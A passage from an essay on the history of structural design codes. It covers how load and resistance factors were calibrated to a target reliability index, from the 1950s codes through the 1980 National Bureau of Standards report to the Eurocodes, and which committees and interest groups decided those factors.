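The remedy was to give each load its own factor, and to give strength one too. Engineers also began to compare the loads with the strength of a member at failure instead of with an elastic stress. By 1980, the American Concrete Institute's code for concrete beams required

0.9 × strength ≥ 1.4 × dead load + 1.7 × live load

Dead load is the weight of the building itself, and live load is the weight that comes and goes, such as people and furniture. Live load gets the larger factor because it is harder to predict, and the 0.9 reduces the calculated strength in case a beam turns out weaker. AISC had a similar rule for steel, but it multiplied both loads by 1.7 and did not reduce the strength.

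Separate factors can catch the weak tower if the code reduces a load that helps the structure. One combination in the 1980 report multiplies the dead load by 0.9 and the wind load by 1.3. The tower's net tension is then 1.3 × 500 − 0.9 × 400 = 290 psi, more than the 200 psi it can bear, so the design fails the check.

The new format didn't settle what the factors should be. Simpson, in *The New ACI Code*, explains that the concrete code of 1956 allowed strength design without requiring any particular load factors. An appendix recommended using whichever was larger, 1.2 times dead load plus 2.4 times live load, or 1.8 times both. ACI's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the factors in the 1963 code as 1.5 and 1.8. For a beam with equal dead and live loads, the recommended multiple of the total load was therefore 1.8 in 1956, 1.65 in 1963 and 1.55 under the later rule. (Dividing the last figure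 by 0.9, to allow for the reduced strength, brings it back to 1.72.)

The National Bureau of Standards concluded that committees had chosen these factors "more or less on the basis of subjective judgment". The improvement over a single factor could be small. If snow counts as live load, the factors of 1.4 and 1.7 would let the heavy roof in the earlier example take 4.1 times its design snow and the light roof 2.4 times, compared with 4.3 and 2.3 times under the single factor.

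European committees used statistics more, but only for part of the calculation. According to Beckmann, the European concrete committee used data on materials in the 1960s to set factors of about 1.5 for concrete and 1.15 for reinforcing steel. It then chose a load factor of about 1.5 to keep overall safety the same as under the old codes. For steel, the combined factor was 1.15 × 1.5, or about 1.7, in line with those codes. Beckmann concludes that the new method was no more rational than the old in terms of the safety it really provided.

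### The Soviet and East European precedent

Eastern Europe adopted separate factors and limit states earlier than the West. Even earlier, in 1929, the Soviet engineer N. F. Khotsialov proposed designing structures to a target probability of failure. Perel'muter says that Khotsialov's phrase about designing with the possibility of an accident in mind met strong resistance, and that engineers rejected his ideas for a long time.

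Szalai and Lenkei (1992) describe what followed in *Hungarian Experience in Structural Design Coding*. In 1938 the Soviet Union began to calculate the strength of concrete structures at failure, still with a single safety factor. Hungary issued concrete rules based on allowable stress in November 1949, then switched to separate safety factors in December 1950. Many Hungarian engineers had reservations, but the engineer I. Menyhárd got the method adopted by appealing to the Soviet example.

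The Soviet Union had not yet made the same change in 1952, when a scientific council in Moscow debated it. Opponents warned that it would confuse engineers and cause economic damage. A. A. Gvozdev, who had developed the method, pointed to two Hungarian students in the room and replied that Hungary had used it for two years without difficulty. The new Soviet code took effect in 1955, and Poland, Bulgaria and Romania followed by the end of the decade.

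According to Perel'muter, Soviet code writers openly admitted that they lacked the statistics to justify their safety factors, so they adjusted the factors to reproduce designs that experience had already proved. The adjusted factors saved 3 to 10 percent on roof trusses, but made almost no difference to crane girders and left some columns slightly heavier. Galambos therefore seems to have overstated the Soviet use of probability in 1972, when he listed Russia among the countries whose standards applied probability theory directly.

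The East European codes generally accepted more risk than later Western recommendations, partly because governments wanted to save materials. Szalai and Lenkei argue that four decades of use have vindicated the lower safety level, as long as influences that statistics can't capture, such as errors in the structural model, don't matter much. But they also mention that designers often compensated for the daring codes. So some of the good record may be due to strength that the codes did not require.

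Britain's 1972 concrete code, CP110, used separate factors too. Its preface, which Perel'muter quotes, says that the statistics were insufficient and that the factors came from current practice. It argues that separate factors would be easier for later committees to correct as they learned how much loads and strengths vary. In 1980, the National Bureau of Standards report used data on this variation to calculate load factors for American buildings.

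## How a code is calibrated to a target reliability

To calibrate a structural code, engineers search for load and resistance factors that bring ordinary designs close to a target reliability index, β. The factors correspond to an AI system's conservatism parameter, and β to the target level. The National Bureau of Standards did this for all the common American building materials together in a 1980 report. The report's best-known rule requires a structure to carry 1.2 times its dead load plus 1.6 times its live load.

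### From Freudenthal to Cornell

After the Second World War, British and American civil engineers each set up a committee to find a more rational basis for safety factors. According to Galambos, both committees included someone with a background in aircraft design, where wartime work had led engineers to treat loads and material properties as random. Freudenthal (1956), part of the American committee's findings, set out how to calculate safety factors from the expected variation in loads and strengths, together with the economic considerations.

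The full form of this calculation needs complete probability distributions, and few existed. As late as 1972, Galambos wrote that engineers lacked them even for live loads and the yield stress of steel. He thought engineers might never have them for some other uncertainties, such as random imperfections in construction.

Cornell's *A Probability-Based Structural Code* (1969) proposed a format that needed only averages and measures of spread, such as standard deviations. A committee can estimate these from a fairly modest sample, but it needs far more data to learn how often extreme values occur. Galambos's *Load and Resistance Factor Design* (1981), an account of the American work, dates the first steel specification of this kind to 1974, in Canada.

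Galambos had been leading similar research on steel buildings at Washington University in St. Louis since 1969. The loads were the hardest part, because the committee for a single material could not settle them alone. Snow weighs the same on a steel roof as on a timber one, and many buildings contain both materials. Ellingwood's history for NIST describes the danger that the committees would write conflicting load rules. In the summer of 1979, Ellingwood brought Galambos, Cornell and James MacGregor, a specialist in concrete, to the Bureau to work out a common set.

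They first calculated β for members designed under the existing codes and looked at how much it varied. They then set targets based on those values, derived load factors from the targets, and drew charts that the committee for each material could use to choose its own resistance factors.

### What existing designs achieved

The four engineers first needed statistics for loads, and took most of them from the subcommittees responsible for each type of load in the national standard. "Variation" is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, and every figure except the one for dead load is for the largest load in 50 years.

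| Load | Mean, as a multiple of the nominal load in the code | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 1.05 | 10% |
| Live | 1.00 | 25% |
| Snow | 0.82 | 26% |
| Wind | 0.78 | 37% |
| Earthquake | depends on the site | over 100% |

They estimated strength by multiplying three ratios. For a compact steel beam, laboratory tests gave strengths averaging 1.02 times what theory predicted, the steel yielded at an average of 1.05 times its specified stress, and the dimensions were right on average. The mean strength was therefore 1.02 × 1.05 × 1.00, or 1.07 times the nominal strength. The variations of the three ratios were 6, 10 and 5 percent, which combine to about 13 percent (the square root of the sum of their squares).

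Some of these inputs rested partly on judgement. Galambos describes the figures for steel beams as the best that a number of experienced people could come up with. Under the National Bureau of Standards report, an engineer with little data could estimate a range that would hold about 95 percent of the values and use a quarter of its width as the standard deviation. A range of 80 to 120, for example, would give a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, or 10 percent of the mean.

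These statistics can be used to calculate β for a beam. This example uses invented loads and the report's statistics for steel. The nominal dead load is 1 and the nominal live load is 2, so the mean loads are 1.05 and 2.0, with variations of 10 and 25 percent. The mean total load is 3.05. The standard deviations are 0.105 and 0.5, which combine to 0.51, or 16.8 percent of the mean total.

A convenient approximation treats load and strength as lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve:

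β ≈ ln(mean strength / mean load) / √(variation of strength² + variation of load²)

The denominator is √(0.13² + 0.168²), or 0.212. Under the old factor of safety of 5/3, the beam needed a nominal strength of 5/3 × 3 = 5.0, which gave it a mean strength of 5.35. Its β was ln(5.35/3.05)/0.212, or 2.65.

The same factor of safety gives a different β when the mix of loads changes. If the live load is half the dead load, β rises to 3.26, and if it is five times the dead load, β falls to 2.33. The heavy and light concrete roofs differed for the same reason.

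The four engineers used a more elaborate method than this formula because simpler methods could give different values of β for the same failure, depending on how the failure condition was written. A steel beam fails in bending when the bending moment exceeds the beam's strength, or equivalently when the stress exceeds the yield stress. For one beam in the report, a simple method gave a β of 3.97 when the engineers wrote the condition in terms of strength and 4.28 when they wrote it in terms of stress. The second figure implies a failure probability about a quarter as large.

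The advanced method removes this ambiguity. It measures β as the shortest distance, in standard deviations, from the average case to the boundary where the beam fails, and that boundary is the same however one writes the condition. For this beam it gave 5.14. (Part of the increase came from a more realistic distribution for the yield stress, and the choice of distribution can matter a good deal for rare failures.)

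Another difficulty was that loads seldom peak together. The engineers assumed that the worst combination occurs when one load is at its highest in 50 years and the others are at ordinary levels. These ordinary levels can be low. Pinkham and Hansell, in *An Introduction to Load and Resistance Factor Design for Steel Buildings*, cite surveys in which the average live load in offices at any one moment was 12 pounds per square foot, about a quarter of the load in the code.

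The results varied a great deal from one kind of member to another.

| Member and loads | β under the codes of the late 1970s |
|---|---|
| Steel beam, dead and live | 2.5 |
| Reinforced concrete beam, dead and live | 2.8 |
| Factory-made prestressed concrete beam, dead and live | 3.6 |
| Concrete beam with minimum reinforcement against shear, dead and live | 2.0 |
| Glued-laminated timber beam, dead and live | 2.2 to 2.6 |
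| Brick wall, inspected workmanship, dead and live | 7.4 |
| The same wall, uninspected | 4.7 |
| Steel beam, earthquake in Los Angeles | 1.5 |

These are typical values, and β for each kind of member also depended on the size of the loads and the floor area it supported. Across all the designs, β ranged from 1.5, for some metal members in tension, to over 7. Taken literally, these values correspond to failure probabilities from about 7 in 100 to less than one in a trillion. The brick walls had such a high β because inspected walls carried, on average, more than five times their nominal strength in tests.

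Reliability could vary even within a single material's code. Galambos designed a two-span beam by both methods allowed in the 1978 steel specification. The allowable stress method required a section weighing 62 pounds per foot and gave a β of 5.6. The other method, which takes into account the beam's ability to keep carrying load after parts of it yield, allowed a section weighing 50 pounds per foot and gave a β of 3.5. (He took the mean strength as 1.17 times the nominal strength, but his table lists 1.11 for such beams, which would give β values of about 5.3 and 3.2.) Designers could choose either method, but the specification did not show how much the choice affected safety.

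### Choosing the targets

The engineers chose target β values of 3.0 for dead load with live load or snow, 2.5 when wind was the main varying load, and 1.75 for earthquakes. They took these from existing designs. Many beams and columns had a β between 2.5 and 3.0 under common loads, and the profession generally agreed that such designs were satisfactory. Ellingwood mentions professional consensus and legislation as other possible sources of a target.

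The lower targets for wind and earthquakes are harder to defend. Over fifty years, a β of 1.75 means a notional failure probability of about 4 in 100, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a β of 3.0. The difference goes back to an old concession in the codes, which let designers increase the allowable stress by a third when they included wind or earthquake, because several loads are unlikely to peak together. But where wind is nearly the only load, there is little else to peak with it, so the concession reduces the safety margin. In such cases the existing β was close to 2.

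The National Bureau of Standards report gave the profession four ways to resolve the discrepancy. Engineers could show that their wind and earthquake calculations were more cautious than they looked, show that the margin for ordinary loads was larger than necessary, explain why less safety was appropriate against wind and earthquakes, or agree to raise the factors. The report said that there were arguments for and against each option, and that it was not the place to choose between them.

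In the meantime they kept roughly to existing practice. They pointed out that a building's cladding carries some of the wind load, and that wind acts on many members at once, not all of which will be weaker than expected. Their calculation left these effects out. They also observed that the lower values did not seem to be causing problems in buildings. This is fairly good evidence for wind, because strong winds are frequent, but weaker evidence for earthquakes, because many buildings never experience a severe one.

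The target was even lower, 2.0, for cases where wind acts against the weight of a structure, as it did at Ferrybridge. The engineers calculated that a target of 2.5 would have required a wind factor of 1.5 instead of 1.3. They kept 1.3 because it was more consistent with their other rules and didn't make designs more conservative than existing practice.

### Fitting the load factors

A target for β leads directly to a pair of factors for any one beam. Take the hypothetical beam from the start of this report, with a mean strength of 400, a mean load of 250, standard deviations of 40 and 30, and a β of 3.0. The beam is on the point of failure when load and strength are equal. They could be equal at many values, but the most probable one, called the design point, is

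strength: 400 − 3.0 × 40² / 50 = 304

load: 250 + 3.0 × 30² / 50 = 304

where 50 is the combined standard deviation. A rule that multiplies the mean load by 304/250, or 1.22, and the mean strength by 304/400, or 0.76, would therefore just pass this beam and reject a weaker one. Strength gets the larger correction because it varies more. (Codes apply their factors to nominal values instead of means, which changes the numbers but not the principle.)

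Every beam has its own ideal pair, however, and designers want one set of factors that they can remember. The engineers therefore looked for the set that came closest on the whole. For each ratio of live to dead load, they calculated the nominal strength that would give exactly the target β, and compared it with the strength that a simple rule would require. They then chose the factors that made this sum as small as possible:

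Σ weight × (strength for the target β − strength under the rule)²

In the illustration above, with a live load twice the dead load, a β of exactly 3.0 requires a nominal strength of 5.38. A rule of 1.2 times dead load plus 1.6 times live load, with a resistance factor of 0.85, requires 5.18. The error of about 0.2 is squared, multiplied by a weight for how common such beams are, and added to the sum. Squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones. It also means that a rule that is too weak is penalised as much as one that is too strong by the same amount. The engineers knew they could have penalised weakness more heavily, or included the cost of failure, but they preferred a simple function for a first attempt.

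They estimated the weights themselves. For steel, they gave 35 percent of the weight to beams whose live load is twice the dead load, and only 3 percent to those whose live load is five times the dead load. For reinforced concrete, which is heavier, they gave 45 percent to beams whose live load is half the dead load. They acknowledged that they lacked extensive data for these weights, but found that the range of ratios affected the answer much more than the weights within it.

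The best factor for dead load was about 1.10, which is low because dead load varies little and its mean is 1.05 times the nominal value. The engineers used 1.2 anyway, because "it is doubtful that the profession would accept this low a value".

Even with the dead-load factor fixed at 1.2, the best live-load and resistance factors differed by material. For steel beams under live load, they were 2.10 and 0.96. For one grade of reinforced concrete they were 1.83 and 0.87, and for timber 1.38 and 0.59. The engineers wanted a single factor for live load and snow, and resistance factors of about 0.80 to 0.85 for steel and concrete beams, so that committees would have room to adjust them later. Both 1.6 and 1.7 met these conditions, and the engineers chose 1.6 to leave slightly more room.

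Lowering the load factor from 2.10 to 1.6 mostly has little effect on the required strength, because a lower resistance factor can offset it. With the load factor at 1.6, the best resistance factor for steel beams fell from 0.96 to 0.78. When the live load is twice the dead load, the two pairs of factors require almost exactly the same strength. The difference is larger at the extremes, where the compromise requires about 9 percent more strength than the best fit if the live load is half the dead load, and about 3 percent less if it is five times the dead load.

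The final rules were as follows, where D is dead load, L live load, S snow, W wind and E earthquake.

| Main varying load | Strength required | Target β |
|---|---|---|
| Live | 1.2D + 1.6L | 3.0 |
| Snow | 1.2D + 1.6S + (0.5L or 0.8W) | 3.0 |
| Wind | 1.2D + 1.3W + 0.5L | 2.5 |
| Earthquake | 1.2D + 1.5E + (0.5L or 0.2S) | 1.75 |
| Wind or earthquake acting against dead load | 0.9D − (1.3W or 1.5E) | 2.0 |

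Another rule, 1.4D, covers structures that carry little except their own weight. It sets the required strength when the live load is less than about an eighth of the dead load.

Some of these numbers also differ from the calculated values. The best fit for steel beams in earthquakes was a load factor of 2.31 with a resistance factor of 1.25, which would have meant counting on more than the nominal strength. The engineers reduced the load factor until the resistance factor fell to the usual range. The calculation also gave a snow load factor close to zero for earthquakes, but the engineers thought it sensible to specify 0.2 for places that get both snow and earthquakes.

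### Choosing the resistance factors

The committee for each material could then choose how strong its members had to be. The report gave them charts from which they could read β for a proposed resistance factor, or the resistance factor for a desired β. The same calculation is easy to do by hand for the illustrative steel beam, with a nominal dead load of 1 and live load of 2. The rule is

resistance factor × nominal strength ≥ 1.2 × 1 + 1.6 × 2 = 4.4

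With a resistance factor of 0.9, the nominal strength must be at least 4.89. The mean strength is 1.07 times that, or 5.23, and

β = ln(5.23 / 3.05) / 0.212 = 2.5

With a resistance factor of 0.8, the nominal strength must be 5.5, the mean strength is 5.89, and β is 3.1. The stricter factor makes the beam 12.5 percent stronger and reduces the notional failure probability from about 5.5 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,000. The advanced method gave almost the same β values for similar steel beams, 2.5 for a factor of 0.9 and 3.0 to 3.1 for 0.8.

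A resistance factor of 0.85 gives a β of 2.8, not much more than the 2.65 under the old factor of safety. The advantage of the new rule is that β depends much less on the mix of loads.

| Live load divided by dead load | β under the old factor of 5/3 | β under the new rule, resistance factor 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| 2 | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 2.65 |

The new rule requires somewhat less strength in beams that carry mainly their own weight and more in beams that carry mainly people and furniture. In the National Bureau of Standards report's comparison, a typical steel roof beam would need to be about 4 percent stronger than before, and a typical floor beam could be about 4 percent weaker.

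A committee could also require more safety where a failure would be worse. In its examples for concrete members, the report used a β of 3.0 for failures that give warning, such as a beam that sags as its steel yields, and 3.5 for sudden failures. Beams reinforced against shear had an existing β of 1.9 to 2.4, so a target of 3.5 would have required them to be substantially stronger.

Steel designers had traditionally used larger safety factors for bolts and welds than for the members they join. Pinkham and Hansell report a recommended β of 4.5 for connections and 3.0 for members. By 1981 Galambos's provisional factors gave connections about 4.0. A higher target for connections was sensible because a connection costs little compared with the damage its failure can do, but the NBS engineers acknowledged that the failure probability behind the target had been set arbitrarily.

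The committees did not have to meet the target of 3.0 that the engineers had used to derive the load factors, and some chose a lower one. In 1981 Galambos listed a provisional resistance factor of 0.85 for steel beams. By 2010 the steel manual used 0.90, according to *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications* (Nowak and Iatsko, 2017). *Keeping Pace with Evolving Load Standards* (Rosowsky, Gromala and Line, 2006) gives a reliability range of 2.2 to 2.7 for steel beams designed by the new method, and reports that the writers of the timber standard aimed for 2.3 to 2.5. The reliability of an actual beam therefore also depended on a second decision, made by a different committee.

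### Does calibration preserve old mistakes?

If the old safety factors were guesses, a code that reproduces their average reliability may only apply those guesses more consistently. The engineer Dennis Mertz raises this objection about bridges in ASPIRE's *AASHTO LRFD* (2008). The American bridge code was calibrated to a sample of existing designs, whose members had an average failure probability of about 2 in 10,000, or a β of 3.5. Some existing short bridges had a β of 1.5, or a failure probability of about 6 in 100, yet engineers did not consider them unsafe. Mertz concludes that new bridges are more uniformly safe, but that the level of safety is "still relatively subjective".

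The four engineers anticipated the point in 1980. They replied that codes evolve, so changes have to be made "cautiously and deliberately", and that the new rules should produce much the same designs overall. They allowed for some designs to change, since otherwise there would be no reason to adopt the rules. The calculation had exposed unintended differences, such as the weakness of concrete beams in shear, which committees could now correct.

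This is a good reason not to change everything at once, but it does not show that the average is right. Brick walls with a β of 7.4 and steel beams with a β of 2.5 had both served well enough to satisfy the profession. If 2.5 is enough for steel, the walls were probably much stronger than they needed to be, and satisfactory service would not have revealed it. The report suggested that the masonry committee might reduce the margin for walls loaded near their centre and perhaps increase it for walls loaded near one edge, where β fell to about 3. It left the decision to the committee.

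I think the best argument for calibrating to past practice follows from β being notional. The calculation leaves out human error and some of the bridge's strength. Mertz explains that when one girder begins to give way, the others take over part of its load, so the whole bridge is safer than any single girder. A committee that started from an acceptable death rate and designed members to match it would carry these omissions into the code. If it instead compares new designs with old ones using the same calculation, most of the error affects both and cancels.

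The errors cancel only if the new structures resemble the old ones in relevant ways, and the larger cooling towers did not. The four engineers likewise restricted their factors to buildings and similar structures, and excluded vehicle loads on bridges and sudden loads inside nuclear reactor containments.

### Recalibrating with better data

The national load standard adopted the new factors in 1982. According to Ellingwood's history, they stayed essentially unchanged in the editions up to 1998, although Rosowsky and colleagues say that load factors changed several times after 1993. The statistics have needed more revision than the reliability targets.

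Snow shows how a single national factor can meet its target on average and still miss it in a particular town. The 1980 report combined data from eight sites in the northern United States and put the variation of the heaviest snow load in 50 years at 26 percent. Rosowsky and colleagues used newer regional models in which it was between 53 and 60 percent. For timber members, they calculated β values from 1.9 to 3.5, compared with the target of 2.3 to 2.5. Most of the spread came from differences in snow and wind between sites. They recommended updating the load data and considering separate load models for different places, but did not conclude that timber buildings were unsafe.

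The shortage of data was more serious for bridges. When engineers calibrated the American bridge code in the 1980s, they took their live loads from a Canadian survey of fewer than 10,000 trucks because they had nothing better. By the time Nowak and Iatsko repeated the calibration, sensors in the road had weighed 34 million vehicles at 37 places in 18 states. Nowak and Iatsko calculated the bending and shear that these vehicles would cause in bridges of different lengths, then extrapolated to estimate the heaviest load in 75 years.

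Surprisingly, bridges designed under the old code still had a β of about 3.5, with little variation between types. But nearly all of the safety margin was in the load factors. The code multiplied most dead load by 1.25, the weight of the road surface by 1.50 and live load by 1.75, and it did not reduce the strength of steel and prestressed concrete girders.

Nowak and Iatsko found that these load factors were higher than the values at the design point. The original calibration set them so that the factored load was two standard deviations above the mean, then adjusted the resistance factors to reach the target reliability. At the design point, the dead load factors were between 1.05 and 1.17, the live load factors were mostly between 1.4 and 1.55, and the resistance factor for steel was 0.85 instead of 1.00.

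They then rounded the results, much as the four engineers had done in 1980. They recommended factors of 1.20 for all dead load, to keep the code simple, and 1.60 for live load, to be conservative. Since both were higher than the calculation required, they raised the resistance factor for steel and prestressed concrete in bending to 0.90. American building codes use the same factors.

The change would have little effect on the bridges. If the dead and live loads are both 1, the old rule requires a steel girder to have a nominal strength of 1.25 + 1.75 = 3.0, and the proposed rule requires (1.20 + 1.60)/0.90 = 3.11, about 4 percent more. Nowak and Iatsko report increases of 3 to 5 percent in the required bending strength.

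Nowak and Iatsko found one error that new factors could not properly correct. The heaviest real trucks exceeded the code's standard design load by more on short spans than on longer ones. A higher load factor would strengthen short bridges, but it would also add unnecessary strength to all the others. They concluded that the design load for short spans has to increase.

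## Who decided how safe buildings should be

The load factors that the four engineers published in 1980 had no legal force. Before the factor of 1.6 on live load could bind a designer, a national committee had to approve it, the committee for each building material had to adopt it, and a state or city had to make it law.

### From a research report to the law

The national committee, A58, wrote the American standard for the loads that buildings must carry. The committee was much older than the idea of a target reliability, and had written the National Bureau of Standards' *American Standard Building Code Requirements for Minimum Design Loads in Buildings* (1945). By 1980 its members came from research, industry, building-code groups, professional bodies and trade associations. According to the National Bureau of Standards report, A58 approved a standard only after affected parties had had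 a chance to comment and the committee had treated opposing views fairly.

The four engineers left the decision to the A58 committee. They expected public discussion and then a ballot under the rules of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which oversees voluntary standards. The committee approved the load factors, which appeared in ANSI's *American national standard minimum design loads for buildings and other structures* (1982). The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) took over the standard in 1985 and renamed it ASCE 7.

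*ASCE 7 and the Standards Development Process* (Goupil, 2013) explains how ASCE ballots work. A small group writes a proposal, and a subcommittee votes on it. Members can attach comments to their votes, and the subcommittee must resolve every comment, often by changing the proposal and voting again. The main committee then goes through the same steps and can reject what the subcommittee approved. Finally, anyone may comment for at least 45 days. Goupil, who directed the part of ASCE responsible for the standard, writes that consensus requires hearing every voice but not unanimous agreement.

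A58's approval did not oblige the material committees to use the new factors, and the committees adopted them at different times. According to Ellingwood's history for NIST, the factors entered the steel specification in 1986, a timber standard in 1995, and an appendix to the concrete code in 1996. The International Building Code followed in 2000. The International Code Council, a private organisation, writes this model code for governments to adopt.

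The factors became law only when governments adopted them. According to STRUCTURE magazine (2005), a new edition of the load standard usually comes out first, new model codes follow within months, and states and local authorities then gradually adopt those codes as the basis for their own regulations.

A code can adopt a standard by reference, naming it instead of reprinting it. The International Building Code originally copied its load combinations from an early edition of ASCE 7, and small discrepancies later appeared between the two documents. In *Changes to load combinations in section 1605 of the 2021 IBC*, the forum user jar546 reproduces a proposal to delete the copy because of these discrepancies. The proposal also refers to a set of allowable stress combinations left over from older codes, so a version of the old method stayed legal alongside the new one where governments adopted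 the model code.

Adoption by reference can also mean engineers have to pay to read the rules they must follow. In *Codes for the BS£££, EC999 or Codes-U-Like?*, the British engineer Beal (1995) complained that the British Standards Institution (BSI) was charging its "captive customers" more than ever, partly by splitting codes into more and more parts.

### Loads for every building, strength for each material

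A58 had authority over only one side of the design rule. It chose the loads and the factors that multiply them. The committees for steel, concrete, timber and other materials decided how to calculate strength and how far to reduce it.

With common load factors, a designer can multiply the weight of a crowd by the same number for a concrete floor and the steel beam under it.

The four engineers left the material committees to decide how safe to be. They derived the load factors using a β of 3.0, but wrote that they did not intend to "dictate" any value and saw no reason to force the same β on every material. They thought the committees knew more about how their materials behave.

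The reliability of a steel beam therefore depended on separate choices by two bodies. The A58 committee set the load factor at 1.6 and AISC set the resistance factor at 0.90, which together give a reliability index (β) of about 2.5 instead of 3.0.

AISC had the expertise to make this choice, but it also represents the steel industry, which competes with concrete and timber, and a smaller margin makes steel buildings cheaper. That doesn't show competition influenced the choice. For the illustrative beam in the last section, a resistance factor of 0.90 requires only about 2 percent less strength than the old factor of safety did, so AISC may have wanted to keep beams much as they were.

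The designer of an ordinary building only applies the factors. According to the four engineers, the designer of an unusual structure may also have to identify the limit states and decide how safe the structure should be against each.

The engineers also declined to decide whether buildings should be less reliable against wind and earthquakes than against snow and furniture. They set out the options described earlier and called for a "profession-wide debate". In the meantime, their load factors kept the difference.

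If the debate never happened, or reached no conclusion, that difference would remain by default. How much more risk people should bear in an earthquake is only partly an engineering question, and a debate within the profession would have left out most of the people who bear the risk.

### Was the host neutral?

Ellingwood thinks the project would probably have failed if another organisation had hosted it. He says engineers saw the Bureau's building research centre as representing the whole profession rather than a special interest. The Bureau had published work on minimum live loads as early as 1924, and by the 1970s it ran A58's secretariat.

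This explanation is plausible, because the concrete industry might well have distrusted load factors that came from a steel institute. But Ellingwood is describing his own project. He led the research and administered the secretariat of the committee that would vote on it. Nobody tried the same thing under a different host, so there is nothing to compare it with. He also credits the success to the researchers' understanding of both structural engineering and probability, which could have mattered just as much.

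The four researchers were not independent of A58, though the Bureau may have been neutral between steel and concrete. All four belonged to A58's subcommittee on load factors, which reviewed their report. The other members were five more experts and the heads of the committees for individual loads.

The researchers also considered how the profession would react when they chose the numbers, as when they raised the dead-load factor to 1.2. The need for approval made that rule more cautious, but it could equally have made a rule less cautious if the calculation had called for an unpopular increase.

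### Europe's shared method and national numbers

The Eurocodes give European countries a shared method of calculation but let each country set many of the numbers, which are called nationally determined parameters. The code usually recommends a value for each, which a country can accept or replace in its national annex. The British annex to the basic Eurocode, for example, gives the load factors and specifies which combinations of loads designers should check. King reports in *Eurocode design factors and limits* that BSI published a draft for public comment.

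Countries can also vary reliability by type of building. Calgaro and Gulvanessian, who helped to draft the basic Eurocode, explain its three classes in *Management of reliability and risk in the Eurocode System*. The recommended minimum β over fifty years is 3.3 for the lowest class, 3.8 for ordinary houses and offices, and 4.3 for the highest. A country can apply the classes by multiplying the load factors by 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1, so a load factor of 1.5 becomes 1.35 in the lowest class and 1.65 in the highest.

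This arrangement lets each government answer for the safety of its own buildings, but the same code can produce quite different levels of safety. In *Reliability of structural members designed with the Eurocodes NDPs*, the Joint Research Centre study mentioned earlier, Markova, Sousa and colleagues calculated β for beams, columns, slabs, ties and walls under the choices of 20 countries. β ranged from 2.9 to 6.8 at one typical load ratio, 0.4.

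National choice explains only part of that range. The Latvian slab at the bottom was in the category for churches, theatres and cinemas, and the British wall at the top was in a sports facility. They differ in material, use and how loads are combined, as well as in country. Even under a single national load standard, American brick walls had a much higher β than steel beams in 1980.

For the most common uses, β matched the recommended level, but some national choices fell below it. Markova and colleagues single out steel, timber and composite members in buildings such as theatres, concert halls and sports halls. These shortfalls are more worrying than the range, because one failure in such a building could injure many people, which is normally a reason to require more reliability. If both values refer to fifty years, a β of 2.9 means a notional failure probability about 26 times as high as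 the target of 3.8 allows.

Markova and colleagues still conclude that the countries' choices give a generally good level of reliability, partly because a whole structure is normally more reliable than any one of its members. They also recommend further study of the values that the Eurocodes suggest. A country that adopted all of those values might therefore miss the target too.

### Who had a seat

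The people who live and work in buildings had little direct part in these decisions. Ten organisations sent people to the Bureau for a day to advise the four engineers, but none represented tenants or home owners. Six were trade bodies for steel, aluminium, brick and timber, one was the American Concrete Institute, and three did research.

ASCE later set quotas so that no interest could dominate the committee. Goupil gives the rules and the voting membership in 2013:

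| Group | Permitted share | Voting members |
|---|---|---|
| "Consumers" | 20–40% | 22 |
| Producers | 20–40% | 13 |
| General interest, such as academics and building officials | 20–40% | 20 |
| Building officials within that group | 5–15% | 4 |

The "consumers" are consulting engineers, who use the standard rather than the buildings. Occupants have no category of their own. Their closest representatives are probably the four building officials, who held about 7 percent of the vote.

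There are reasonable arguments for a committee like this. Few occupants could judge a proposal about wind pressure coefficients, and any who want to can comment or apply to join. The industries also check each other's proposals. A high factor on dead load, for example, is worse for heavy concrete than for light timber, so the concrete industry has a reason to challenge it. But this rivalry mainly guards against rules that favor one material over another. It does much less to protect the overall level of safety, because every producer benefits if buildings cost less.

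In 2016, home builders and roofers tried to keep a new edition of the standard out of the International Building Code, according to the construction magazine ENR's *Code officials advisory vote approves challenged structural standard* (2016). The new edition raised the design wind pressures for low and flat roofs, mostly in a strip 600 feet wide along about 1,000 miles of the southeastern and Gulf coasts. The National Association of Home Builders (NAHB) estimated that the higher pressures could add $5,000 to the cost of a low-rise building measuring 40 by 60 feet. It also objected to stricter earthquake rules, which it said could add about $6,000 to the cost of a house in some areas. A representative of the roofing contractors argued that there were "no real-world failures" to justify the higher wind pressures.

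Gary Ehrlich, who spoke for the NAHB, was also on the committee that wrote the standard, so the builders could help write it and then oppose it at the next stage. Supporters of the standard also objected to how that stage worked. More than 300 volunteers had spent five years on the new edition, but the Code Council's members heard the case in two-minute statements and one-minute rebuttals. The members also had to accept or reject the whole edition, and rejecting it would have discarded the parts that lowered wind forces, by 30 percent in Portland, Oregon, and by 15 percent in Chicago.

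Members at the hearing supported the standard by 65 votes to 40, but their vote was only advisory. Members approved it in the binding online ballot, according to preliminary results in ENR's *Challengers are losing battle to derail updated structural standard*. Simpson Strong-Tie's *Top 10 Changes to Structural Requirements in the 2018 IBC* confirms that the 2018 code adopted it. Turnout was modest for decisions that would affect so many buildings. No proposal in that round drew more than 780 votes, according to IIBEC's *Online Governmental Consensus Vote Sees Significant Increase in Participation* (2017).

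The builders failed to stop the changes at either stage, which is some evidence that industry does not control the process, but it doesn't show that occupants had a voice. In KCHBA's *More Voters Leads to Better Codes* (2016), a local builders' association's account of the same round of votes, an NAHB official describes the association as "the voice for home buyers". Builders and buyers both want lower prices, but only the buyer will be living in the house if a hurricane hits.

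Similar complaints have arisen about other codes. *NAHB loses influence in 2021 IECC building code development* (Fabris, 2020) reports that environmental groups and some members of the Code Council objected to the number of committee seats the NAHB held for the model energy code. In that case too, online voters overrode the builders on significant changes.

### Disputes over the numbers

Some engineers objected to how the committees derived the factors. Alasdair Beal, who worked for a firm in Leeds, published *What's Wrong With Load Factor Design?* in 1979. His *Discussion of "Probability Based Load Criteria"* (1983) responded to an American paper in which the four engineers assessed existing designs, and they published a reply. In 1997 he was still disputing the origin of the factors in BS 5950, the British steel code, in *Verulam*, a letters column in *The Structural Engineer*.

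The British factors rested heavily on earlier practice. *A deterministic calibration of draft Standard BS 5950* (Chabowski, Judge and colleagues, 1987) compared the strength of structural members under the draft code with their strength under its predecessor, BS 449. The objection that calibration can preserve old mistakes therefore applies to the British factors too.

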